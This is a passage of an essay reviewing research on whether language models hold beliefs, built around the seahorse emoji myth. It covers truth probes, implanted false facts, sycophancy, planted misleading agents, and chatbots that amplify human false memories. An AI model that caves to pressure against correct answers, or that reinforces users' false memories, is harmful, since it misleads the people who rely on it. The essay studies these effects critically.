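Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in hidden states. They count a representation as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

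- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know. This still leaves room for a false belief about an emoji.
- Coherence: it gives opposite readings for "there is a seahorse emoji" and "there is no seahorse emoji", and the same reading when only the wording changes.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is emoji, cities or arithmetic.
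- Use: the model relies on it when producing text. For example, if researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella.

Another view is that a model can write as many different characters, and the helpful assistant is one of them. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Shanahan and colleagues that role-play explains a chatbot's behaviour better than human-like mental states do. On this view, "yes" is what the assistant character says. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical definition that fits this view. A model's "default belief" is what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By that definition, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did believe in the seahorse emoji, at least when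 Vogel asked.

Some sceptics deny that language models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people still keep track of what is true, because this often helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

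Popular errors give the sceptics a better argument. Tracking the truth helps a model predict text only where writers tend to be right. Where most writers are wrong, the best prediction is the error, and a model can predict it without registering whether it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein could answer that the model must also predict the articles that correct the error, and a record of what is true would help with those. But a record of which writers say what would help just as much. Researchers might be able to tell which record a model keeps by examining its hidden states.

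### How researchers train a probe for truth

A linear probe for truth reads from a hidden state whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used plain statements about subjects such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what a Spanish word means. They ran each statement through a model from Meta's Llama 2 family and saved the hidden state at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. The common way to train a probe on such data is logistic regression, which calculates

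p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The language model doesn't change. Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler method. They subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones and used the difference as w. This was about as accurate, and the direction it found had more influence on the model's output.

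A probe has to work on new subjects to be useful. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested an earlier kind of probe, a small neural network, on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe was correct about 82% of the time on scientific facts that it hadn't trained on. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

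Accuracy that far below half suggests that the probe had learned a feature whose correlation with truth reverses when "not" is added. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature could be the association between two things, since "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it isn't. It could also be the likelihood the model assigns to a sentence, which had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for their ordinary statements about cities but −0.63 for the negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement therefore makes it harder for a probe to succeed by following likelihood or association.

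A later paper, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), found that only some models have a consistent truth direction, and that this depends on how capable the model is.

### Why popular errors matter to a truth probe

Testing a probe on negated statements can't separate truth from common opinion. Researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and nearly all of these are also widely believed. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe could score well on such statements by detecting whether most Westerners believe them or whether they are easy to verify online.

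An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first for truth and the second for popularity, and popularity has the stronger effect. Ordinary true statements have the state (1, 2) and ordinary false ones have (−1, −2). The probe uses the difference between their averages, (2, 4), as its weights. A popular misconception has the state (−1, 2), so its score is 2×(−1) + 4×2 = 6, and the probe gives it a 99.8% probability of being true.

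Now suppose half of the true statements in the training set are unpopular, with the state (1, −2), and half of the false ones are popular misconceptions. The averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference is (2, 0). The misconception now scores −2, and its probability falls to about 12%. This correction requires training statements that are true but unpopular or false but popular.

A probe trained without labels has the same weakness. One method looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite readings, as the coherence criterion requires. But popularity also gives opposite readings, because if most people believe there is a seahorse emoji, most people don't believe there is none. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that too many properties pass this test, and note that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

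Christiano and colleagues described a more general version of the problem in 2021, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagined training a "reporter" to answer questions about what an AI system knows. People can reliably grade its answers only when they know the truth themselves. On those questions, a reporter that passes on what the system knows would get the same grades as one that says what a human would think. The two would differ on questions that people get wrong, where grading could favor the wrong answer. For example, a grader who remembers a seahorse emoji would mark down the honest reporter for saying that there isn't one.

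Pretraining may also put popular errors on the "true" side. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows, in a small artificial setting, that a model can learn to separate true from false because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Recognizing that a document has been reliable so far helps the model predict the rest. People who misremember an emoji are mostly right about other things, so their error appears among true statements.

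The probes that researchers have built so far often follow the wrong property. Von Klinski and colleagues gave eight earlier probes three tests in which truth and another property pointed in opposite directions:

| Property | How the test separated it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, so a false answer became more likely |
| A character's belief | The prompt said that a character privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13 |
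| Following instructions | The false answer used the required square brackets and the true one didn't |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed them all after training on elementary facts, including some answers that conflicted with instructions. None of the tests covered common opinion, so even this probe might be tracking common opinion.

A fourth test could use misconceptions that the model reliably rejects, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If a probe classified these as true, it would be following popularity, because the claims are false and the model rejects them. This test would still not separate what the model believes from what is true, because the two agree on these claims. Von Klinski and colleagues' data can't separate them either, because they discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong.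 Separating belief from truth requires a false, unpopular claim that the model accepts, and researchers can create such a case by training the model further.

| Claim | True? | Do many people believe it? | Does the model usually assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis (a model that rejects the myth) | No | Yes | No |
| Cakes normally bake at 450 °F (a model trained to accept this) | No | No | Yes |
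| Unicode has a seahorse emoji (GPT-5) | No | Yes | Yes, in Vogel's test |

As the last row shows, the seahorse example alone can't establish what a probe measures. If a probe classified the claim that a seahorse emoji exists as true, it might be tracking GPT-5's belief or the opinion of the people GPT-5 learned from. Researchers would first have to use the knuckles and cake examples to rule out that the probe tracks how popular a claim is.

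### Changing hidden states to test their effect

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two statements, each labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for the next label. They then replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt with "Chicago" changed to "Toronto", which is in Canada.

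Changes to the hidden states at three places made "TRUE" more likely. One was the name of the city, where the hidden state probably represents the city. Another was the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write the label. The third was the end of the statement, where Marks and Tegmark think the model stores whether the statement is true. In further experiments, they changed hidden states so that the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

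This is good evidence that the states matter, but because the model's task was to label statements, they might represent only which label to write. A test using aquarium icons or umbrellas would be harder, because the prompt wouldn't mention truth. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody yet has a comprehensive test of this kind, because researchers don't know enough about how a model combines its beliefs with everything else.

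Models can also represent what someone else believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about a barista who fills a jug with oat milk and doesn't notice a colleague replacing it with almond milk. In Mistral-7B, a small model, linear probes could detect both what was in the jug and what the barista thought was in it, although far fewer parts of the model carried information about the barista's belief. Adding a direction that represented a false belief raised accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Adding a random direction left accuracy on false beliefs at 33%.

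So a model could represent that people believe a seahorse emoji exists without representing that it does. But the barista's belief was in the prompt, whereas a model has to learn both the truth and the opinion of millions of internet users from the same text, which may make the two harder to keep separate.

### How deeply an implanted fact holds

Slocum and colleagues, who trained models to accept false claims, also measured how deeply the models held those claims. They tested whether a model used the claim in other tasks, defended it under pressure and represented it internally as it does true statements. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.

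The researchers compared this training with a system prompt, an instruction at the start of the conversation, written to make the same claim as convincing as possible. Both methods usually got the model to use the claim in related tasks, but the prompted models often abandoned it when told to answer from common sense or when another model argued against it. The trained models mostly kept their claims, except for some of the most absurd ones. More reasoning made little difference. A version of Qwen3-32B considered both baking temperatures and acknowledged that 350 °F was common advice, but still chose 450 °F.

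An ordinary truth probe did not detect this difference. It usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false for both methods, even though the prompted beliefs collapsed so easily. The researchers then built a stricter probe from a model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. It identified most of the false ones, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible claims, and the claim that a seahorse emoji exists would be similarly plausible.

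Even if a probe can tell an implanted fact from a real one, the model may still believe the implanted fact. The invented documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have picked up traces of this. A model can also seem to believe a fact on one test but not on another. One model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

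In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact that appeared inside a special tag. They counted a reply as showing belief if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the share of such replies rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model often went along with a false fact but nearly always said where the fact came from, which is a useful sign that a model is playing along.

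Sutradhar and Roger also checked the hidden states with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" scored higher when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained a true one. In the trained model, they scored about equally low in both cases. But the trained model gave in to a doubtful user more often than models trained on a single fact. Giving in may therefore show that a model is deferential or that its belief is weak, rather than that it knew the truth all along. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the training targeted the measure itself.

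Role-play usually affects a model much less deeply. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and tested it on claims that people of the time accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training on 300 answers in character moved these claims only 0.05 towards true, and the model defended them in 14.2% of challenges. A more thorough method of character training moved them by 0.124 but raised the defence rate to 62.3%, so a model's behaviour can change considerably with little change in the probe's reading.

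After training on answers in character, the old errors scored 0.43 on this scale, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before training. They may start that high because the probe responds partly to how widely people have believed a claim, or because they are harder to judge than the simple falsehoods that define zero. Testing the model before any role-play, and comparing the old errors with equally difficult falsehoods that nobody ever believed, would help to decide between these explanations.

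### What KaBLE adds

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that tests how models handle other people's beliefs, in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), with results for older models. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Their 2025 paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covered 24 models. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Ignorance of the facts does not explain these errors, since the newest models were over 90% accurate when they only had to judge whether a statement was true, according to a report on the study by Science Media Centre Spain.

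Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, show that models can often distinguish belief from fact, although the title of the 2025 paper suggests they cannot. The models' mistake is often to judge whether a claim is true when the question is about the belief. The study tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The accuracy gap between true and false claims ranged from 50 percentage points for "I vaguely remember" to −14 for "I seriously doubt". When models checked the claim itself in their reasoning, they were right about only 25.1% of false beliefs, compared with 75.8% when they did not. Telling models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think".

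They also reduced how much the models drew on the words of the claim while writing the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while its ability to judge the same claims fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models improved little or not at all, so this causal evidence applies mainly to one small model.

KaBLE tests whether a model can report a user's belief that X, which is different from believing X itself. Still, a model's errors on the test give some evidence of its own view. The truth of X is irrelevant to the question, so a model that answers "no" more often when X is false must be detecting something correlated with falsehood. Researchers could use this to test whether a model believes in the seahorse emoji. If the model confirmed "I believe that Unicode has a seahorse emoji" as readily as the same sentence about an octopus, but often rejected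 the sentence about a drainpipe, it would seem to treat the seahorse emoji as real. This method would work on closed models, but not on a model that always answers KaBLE questions correctly.

### Representing a seahorse emoji without believing in one

Vogel's readings suggest that Llama 3.3 70B combined "seahorse" and "emoji" in its later layers. This doesn't show that the model believed a seahorse emoji exists, because a model needs the same combination to write "there is no seahorse emoji", just as a person has to understand the word "unicorn" to deny that unicorns exist.

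*Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) lists understanding new combinations of words, such as "apple train", as a separate psychological ability from changing one's beliefs about the world because of what someone says. A reader can roughly imagine an apple train without believing that one exists.

Marks and Tegmark's experiment suggests a similar separation inside a model. The hidden state at "Chicago" seemed to represent a city, and the one at the end of the sentence seemed to represent whether the statement about it was true. Vogel applied the lens where the model was about to print an emoji, after a prompt that already said the emoji existed, rather than at either of those kinds of position. To look for a belief, researchers would need to take the hidden state at the end of "Unicode has a seahorse emoji", with no "yes" before it, and compare it with the states for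 the same sentence about an octopus, which has an emoji, and a drainpipe, which doesn't.

### Five measurements of one belief

A model that outputs "There is a seahorse emoji" might believe it. It might represent the claim as false but agree with the user anyway. Or it might have no settled belief, and produce whichever answer the wording of the prompt makes more likely.

| Measurement | The model believes in the emoji | It doesn't, but plays along | It has no settled belief |
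|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | Yes, however neutral or sceptical the question | Yes if the user seems to expect it, otherwise no | Changes with small differences in wording |
| Confidence | High in every wording | High only when the user seems to expect a yes | Middling, or high for opposite answers in different wordings |
| Hidden state, read with a tested truth probe | Like that of a real emoji | Like that of a missing emoji | In between, or different for each prompt |
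| Attempt to write the emoji | Tries, and may blame the display when it fails | Offers a substitute or prints something without objecting | Tries, then may go either way |
| Response to correction | Resists a bare denial but accepts the official list | Agrees at once, without needing evidence | Gives way, and changes back if the user does |

Yes-or-no answers are the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread. GPT-5 said yes every time to Vogel's question, which didn't indicate a preferred answer, so it probably wasn't just agreeing with the questioner. But its votes in three of Opper's polls were mixed, which is evidence against a settled belief, though weak because there were only three votes.

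A 99% probability of the token "yes" means that the model will nearly always write "yes" at that point in that prompt, not that it has a 99% degree of belief that the seahorse emoji exists. If "Is the seahorse missing from Unicode?" also got a 99% "yes", the two answers would contradict each other. Researchers should average over many wordings, including negated ones, before treating the probability as a degree of belief.

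No one seems to have published a truth-probe reading for the seahorse emoji. It would be the most useful of the missing measurements because it could distinguish a model that believes the emoji exists from one that is playing along, even when their answers are identical. The probe would first have to classify the knuckle-cracking myth as false in a model that rejects it and the baking-temperature claim as true in a model trained to accept it.

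A model's attempt to write the emoji reveals the least about its beliefs. All three kinds of model might try, and the failure may come from the output layer whatever the model believes. The model's later text reveals more. Claude Sonnet 4 blamed the display and still insisted that the emoji was in Unicode, as a believer might. The copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in Opper's poll concluded after a few failures that the emoji didn't exist, which is consistent with either a weak belief or no belief. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of something like playing along. It consistently denied that the emoji exists, but still voted to present one when the alternative was poor.

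Some models retract a claim whenever a user objects, so testing how a model responds to correction requires a control. Researchers could object when a model says there is a seahorse emoji, which is false, and, in a separate conversation, when it says there is an octopus emoji, which is true. If it retracted both claims equally often, the retractions would show only that it defers to users. A model's failure to correct itself is also weak evidence that it believes what it said, since models often leave errors in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message.

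When a 2025 model answers with a plain "yes", playing along seems the least likely explanation. To tell whether the model has a real belief or an unsettled one, researchers would need to word the question in many ways, use a validated probe, and set some tasks in which the emoji matters but they don't ask whether it exists.

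## Can users and other models strengthen a shared false belief?

A user who insists on a false claim can make a model more likely to accept it, and so can other models. In several experiments, chatbots and edited pictures also led people to remember details they had never seen. These findings suggest a cycle in which errors pass from models to the web, into people's memories and back into training data. Researchers have measured parts of that cycle, but the rest is conjecture.

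### One model among planted peers

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, defines the Mandela effect as a group's shared false memory of a checkable fact. In practice, the researchers tested one model at a time. They recorded its answer to a question, showed it a conversation in which other agents argued for a wrong answer, and asked again. Their main measure is

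shift rate = correct answers that became wrong / all answers that were correct at first

The 4,838 questions come from 20 tasks in BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Only 219 of them test whether a model can tell true statements from common misconceptions. Others involve identifying a language, closing a sequence of brackets or recommending a film, so much of the test has little to do with remembering facts. A language model chose the most tempting wrong option for each question, and the researchers told the other agents to argue for it.

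In some conversations, all the agents gave similar misleading arguments. In others, five agents had separate roles: one stated the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one agreed, one claimed expertise, and one expressed doubt before giving in. The model answered either immediately or later, using only a summary it had written of what it remembered. These four combinations, plus one condition in which the model answered alone, make five conditions.

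One question was how many tails humans have. The model still answered none after agents without roles argued for three, but it answered three after agents with roles cited "hidden" remnants of tails in the embryo.

The table gives results for six of the 13 models and the average for all of them.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Shift after similar agents | Shift after agents with roles | Shift after similar agents, from a summary |
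|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 35.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 40.3% | 49.1% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 67.0% | 68.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 99.5% | 85.1% |
| Average of 13 | 27.6% | 50.2% | 57.0% | 38.9% |

Every model gave up some correct answers. The researchers describe DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only model misled less by agents with roles than by similar agents. In their figures, the same is true of Llama 3.3 70B and two of the Qwen3 models in the immediate condition, so giving agents roles did not make them more misleading as consistently as the researchers suggest. Some of the changed answers may also be due to sampling. Asking each question twice with no conversation in between would show how many.

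Larger groups of similar agents had more influence, up to about seven. Groups with roles were most persuasive with six agents. With nine or more, the tested models made slightly fewer errors than they did alone. The researchers attribute this to suspicion of such a well-coordinated group. That is possible, but the models had to answer without giving reasons, so we can't tell from their answers whether they were suspicious.

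### Whether the error lasted

The study's "long-term memory" is a written note. The model's weights don't change, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model would repeat the error in a new conversation without the note.

After conversations with similar agents, answering from a note lowered the shift rate for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 recovered almost completely, Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly at all, and Llama 3.1 8B got worse. The general decline may have occurred because writing the note gave the models a chance to reason, which the immediate condition did not. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' own, memory decay, since a written note doesn't decay. In the tails example, the model dismissed the three tails as speculation in its note after the conversation with similar agents. In its note after the conversation with roles, it acknowledged that people have no visible tails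 but deferred to the "collective expert testimony".

The published results don't show how long errors lasted after conversations with roles, because two sets of figures conflict. GPT-5 supposedly had a shift rate of only 1.67% when it answered from its note. Even if it also repeated every error it had made alone, its total error rate could be at most

17.63% + 1.67% × 82.37% ≈ 19.0%

The study reports 39.33%. The figures for ten of the 13 models fail this check in that condition, but every model's figures pass it in the other three kinds of conversation. The 1.67% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 resists lasting influence, although GPT-5's result with similar agents also suggests that it does.

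### How well the remedies worked

The researchers tried two prompts. In "cognitive anchoring", they told the model to settle on its own answer first, treat the other agents' statements as unverified claims, and change its mind only for a much better argument. In "source scrutiny", they told it to look for signs of coordinated persuasion and rate the group's credibility. When the other agents had roles, anchoring cut GPT-4o's immediate shift rate from 56.0% to 17.0%, and scrutiny cut it to 25.2%. With similar agents, anchoring cut the rate from 46.0% to 17.8%, and scrutiny cut it to 26.5%.

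Source scrutiny suits this experiment unusually well because the agents were conspiring. The prompt tells the model to distrust a group that agrees too perfectly, which could also make it reject several experts who agree because they are right.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist misleading agents. After training only on examples of resistance, its shift rate with misleading agents that had roles fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the agents argued for the correct answer, the model abandoned its own correct answer 38.5% of the time. Adding an equal number of examples of accepting good guidance lowered that figure to 1.1%, and the shift rate with misleading agents was 21.5%.

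The researchers take the 1.1% as a sign that the model can still learn from others, but the figure covers only questions the model had already answered correctly. A model that ignored the other agents would also score close to zero. To show whether the model accepts true corrections, the researchers would need to report how often truthful agents changed its wrong answers to right ones.

### How far this resembles the human effect

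People who share a false memory often form it without anyone suggesting it to them, as some did in Prasad and Bainbridge's drawing experiment. In the agent study, the researchers chose the wrong answer and had the other agents argue for it. This is closer to a conformity experiment, in which planted participants all give the same wrong answer to test whether the one real participant goes along.

The two effects are similar in that the planted answers were plausible, and many people who misremember something become more confident when others agree with them. But social reinforcement can explain only how an existing false memory spreads, not why people independently form the same one.

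In a closer equivalent, researchers would first have copies of several models answer questions alone. They would keep the questions on which many gave the same wrong answer, then let the models discuss them without telling any of them to mislead the others. If the discussion led more models to give that answer and made them more confident in it, it would have strengthened an existing error. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong option, so such questions would probably be easy to find.

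### When a user insists

A model can look good at resisting misconceptions simply because it never changes its mind. To detect this, researchers need to challenge both its right answers with false claims and its wrong answers with true ones. A simple measure is

discernment = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers abandoned

A model that corrects 80% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones scores 80% − 10% = 70%. A model that always agrees with the user scores 100% − 100% = 0, and one that never agrees scores 0% − 0% = 0. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) draws a similar distinction, using the label "genuine agreement" when a model agrees with a user's correct claim, such as 18 − 12 = 6.

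In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on academic multiple-choice questions. Most of the experiments used questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting the most plausible wrong option. The models followed false claims from users, but did so more often when the prompt attributed the same claims to an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. Claims also had more influence when the prompt gave their source a better track record. When a user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

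These results count against the idea that models agree with users only to please them. In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim changed the answer about as often in both cases. The models apparently treated the claim as evidence and gave it too much weight.

Shapira and colleagues studied true corrections with a set in which half of the claims were right and the models' own answers were wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed a reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so it seems to resist users partly because it resists claims from any source. These percentages combine true and false claims, so they can't be used to calculate either model's discernment.

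Opus 5 might have been more confident in its answers, so the researchers also compared each model with itself. Prompts against sycophancy made the models less likely to follow users, but also less likely to follow reliable sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models respond less to reliable corrections. Telling a model to stand firm could therefore make it keep a popular error as well as a correct answer.

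Training can also teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) builds on a 2025 finding by Azarbal and colleagues, who trained a model on arithmetic problems in which users gave correct answers and the model confirmed them. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. To avoid this, training would need to include users who are wrong as well as users who are right.

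How a user objects also matters. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenging a model without offering an alternative can make it abandon a correct answer, but that neither such challenges nor repeated questions correct a wrong one. This may be because most questions have many wrong answers, so a model that gives up one may just switch to another. Whether a seahorse emoji exists is a question with only two answers, so "Are you sure?" could work better there, because it hints that the answer is "no".

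Models are more easily persuaded by a written argument than by a bare claim. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models wrong suggestions for reasoning exercises. When the suggestion came with a justification taken from another model's mistaken answer, average performance fell by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting it. Some models that did best without suggestions, such as DeepSeek V3.2, were highly vulnerable to wrong ones. A user who pastes one chatbot's mistaken explanation into another may therefore spread the error more effectively than a user who only states the wrong answer.

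Users should find it especially easy to push a model towards popular misconceptions, because training may already have made the false answer fairly likely. In an invented example, a model favours the truth by 10 to 1 on an obscure question and by 2 to 1 on a question about a popular myth. If a user's insistence shifts the odds fourfold towards the false answer, the model will still favour the truth on the obscure question by 2.5 to 1, but it will favour the myth by 2 to 1. The academic questions in Shapira and colleagues' study don't test this prediction directly.

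Researchers could test whether users and other models strengthen a shared false belief by using both common myths and equally difficult false claims that few people believe. They should also let the model express doubt. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses the answer options "Yes", "No" and "Uncertain", so a model that becomes unsure under pressure isn't counted as agreeing with the user.

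Shapira and colleagues judge a change of mind by the evidence available at the time. By that standard, a model needn't accept a stranger's unsupported claim that there is no seahorse emoji, even though the stranger is right, but it should accept the official Unicode list.

### False memories from chatbots and edited pictures

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. One group then took a memory test immediately. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail, such as a reference to the robbers' car when the robbers had arrived on foot. The questions came from a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script or a chatbot that used a language model. The researchers had instructed the language model to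 agree with people's answers and elaborate on them.

| Condition | False memories immediately | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are average shares of the five false details, not shares of people. The paper says in one place that the chatbot misled 36.4% of users, but that figure comes from an average of 1.82 false memories out of five, which doesn't show how many people had at least one.

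The survey used no AI and still doubled the rate of false memories, so leading questions explain much of the effect. The difference of about ten percentage points between the two chatbots is better evidence of what the model's praise and elaboration added. A week later, people who had talked to the language-model chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who had seen no misleading questions. The gap in the number of false memories between these two groups had narrowed from about 26 points to 16, because the group that saw no misleading questions had made more errors by then.

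Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) divided 200 people into four groups of 50. Everyone had two minutes to look through 24 pictures, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw the pictures again, either unchanged or in a new version, and answered questions about the originals. On the 12 pictures that the researchers had chosen for editing, the false memory rate was 18.9% for people who saw the originals twice and 31.4% for those who saw AI-edited pictures. The rate was 23.7% for people who saw AI-generated videos of the originals and 38.7% for those who saw AI-generated videos of the edited pictures, which is 2.05 times the rate for unchanged pictures.

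The label "AI-enhanced image" didn't prevent the effect. Participants had seen each original for about five seconds and took the test soon after seeing the new version. Some may have answered from the later picture because they assumed it was accurate, without forming a lasting memory. A second test a week later would help distinguish lasting false memories from answers based on that assumption.

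Text from a model can also distort memory of other text. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read a news article, and most then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. The abstract reports that a misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih (2026) writes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that this increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a later study from Georgetown and the University of Washington, misleading summaries of videos reduced the accuracy of people's memories from 84% to 45%, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

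AI can have these effects without any special power over memory. *Face/Off*, a study of invented film remakes, found that deepfake clips distorted memory no more than written descriptions did. It also cites an earlier experiment in which 80% of people formed a false memory of a childhood balloon ride after reading a misleading text, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photograph. AI may matter more because it makes misleading material easy to produce and can respond to each person individually.

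These experiments planted details about a video, picture or article that the participants had just seen. They didn't show that a chatbot can make many people separately "remember" a seahorse emoji from their childhood phones. Researchers could test this by having chatbots casually mention various nonexistent emoji to different groups, then asking a few weeks later which ones people remember using.

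### Does the error come back round?

The proposed cycle has five links, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Link | What researchers have measured | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Models repeat popular errors | Error rates on myths and answers about the seahorse emoji | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| Their errors enter the web | Individual posts and screenshots | How many pages present the errors as true |
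| People form false memories from AI output | Rates for planted details in laboratory experiments | Whether many people come to share an older false memory this way |
| People post those memories | Posts from people who remember a seahorse emoji | Whether AI caused any of those memories |
| Later models learn from the posts | The effect of training on invented documents | The effect of real posts that AI caused |

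Wells quotes Prasad's suggestion that repeated misinformation could create false memories, and reports that Jen Golbeck, who studies AI and trust online, wants to know whether AI reinforces them. The psychologist Aileen Oeberst told Wells that people forget where they learned something sooner than they forget the content. Someone could therefore remember an AI picture of the Monopoly Man with a monocle but forget that a model made it. Prasad and Bainbridge found no monocles when they searched Google Images, so such pictures would also be a new source of exposure to the error.

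People may also mistake a model's contribution for their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants developed ideas with and without a chatbot, and when asked later which ones had involved AI, they often misremembered. This confusion could lead someone to post a chatbot's claim as a personal recollection, though the study didn't test that.

For the cycle to grow, each false post must eventually lead to more than one new false post. If it leads to g new ones on average, and g is less than 1, then N original posts produce a total of

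N / (1 − g)

If each false post leads to an average of 0.2 new ones (g = 0.2), a thousand false posts grow to a total of 1,250 and the process dies out. If g is above 1, the posts keep multiplying until something changes. Because g depends on every link, one weak link can keep it below 1. For example, few people may post about an emoji, or developers may filter the posts out of their training data.

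Users and models don't seem to have kept strengthening each other's false belief in a seahorse emoji. People were already discussing their memories of the emoji in the month of ChatGPT's first known error about it, so models probably didn't start the false memory. The articles and jokes that followed the viral posts may have helped newer models answer correctly, although better training or search could also explain the improvement. A less amusing error would attract fewer corrections and might last longer.

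Researchers could study the whole cycle on a small scale. People who had watched a video would talk to a chatbot that makes one invented error about it, then write down what they remember a week later. The researchers would train a small model on those accounts, have it talk to a new group who had watched the same video, and repeat this for several rounds. A parallel series that began with an accurate chatbot would show how many errors people introduce by themselves. If the planted error became more common with each round, the cycle could sustain itself under those conditions. Researchers would have to measure separately how often real posts reach a model's training data.
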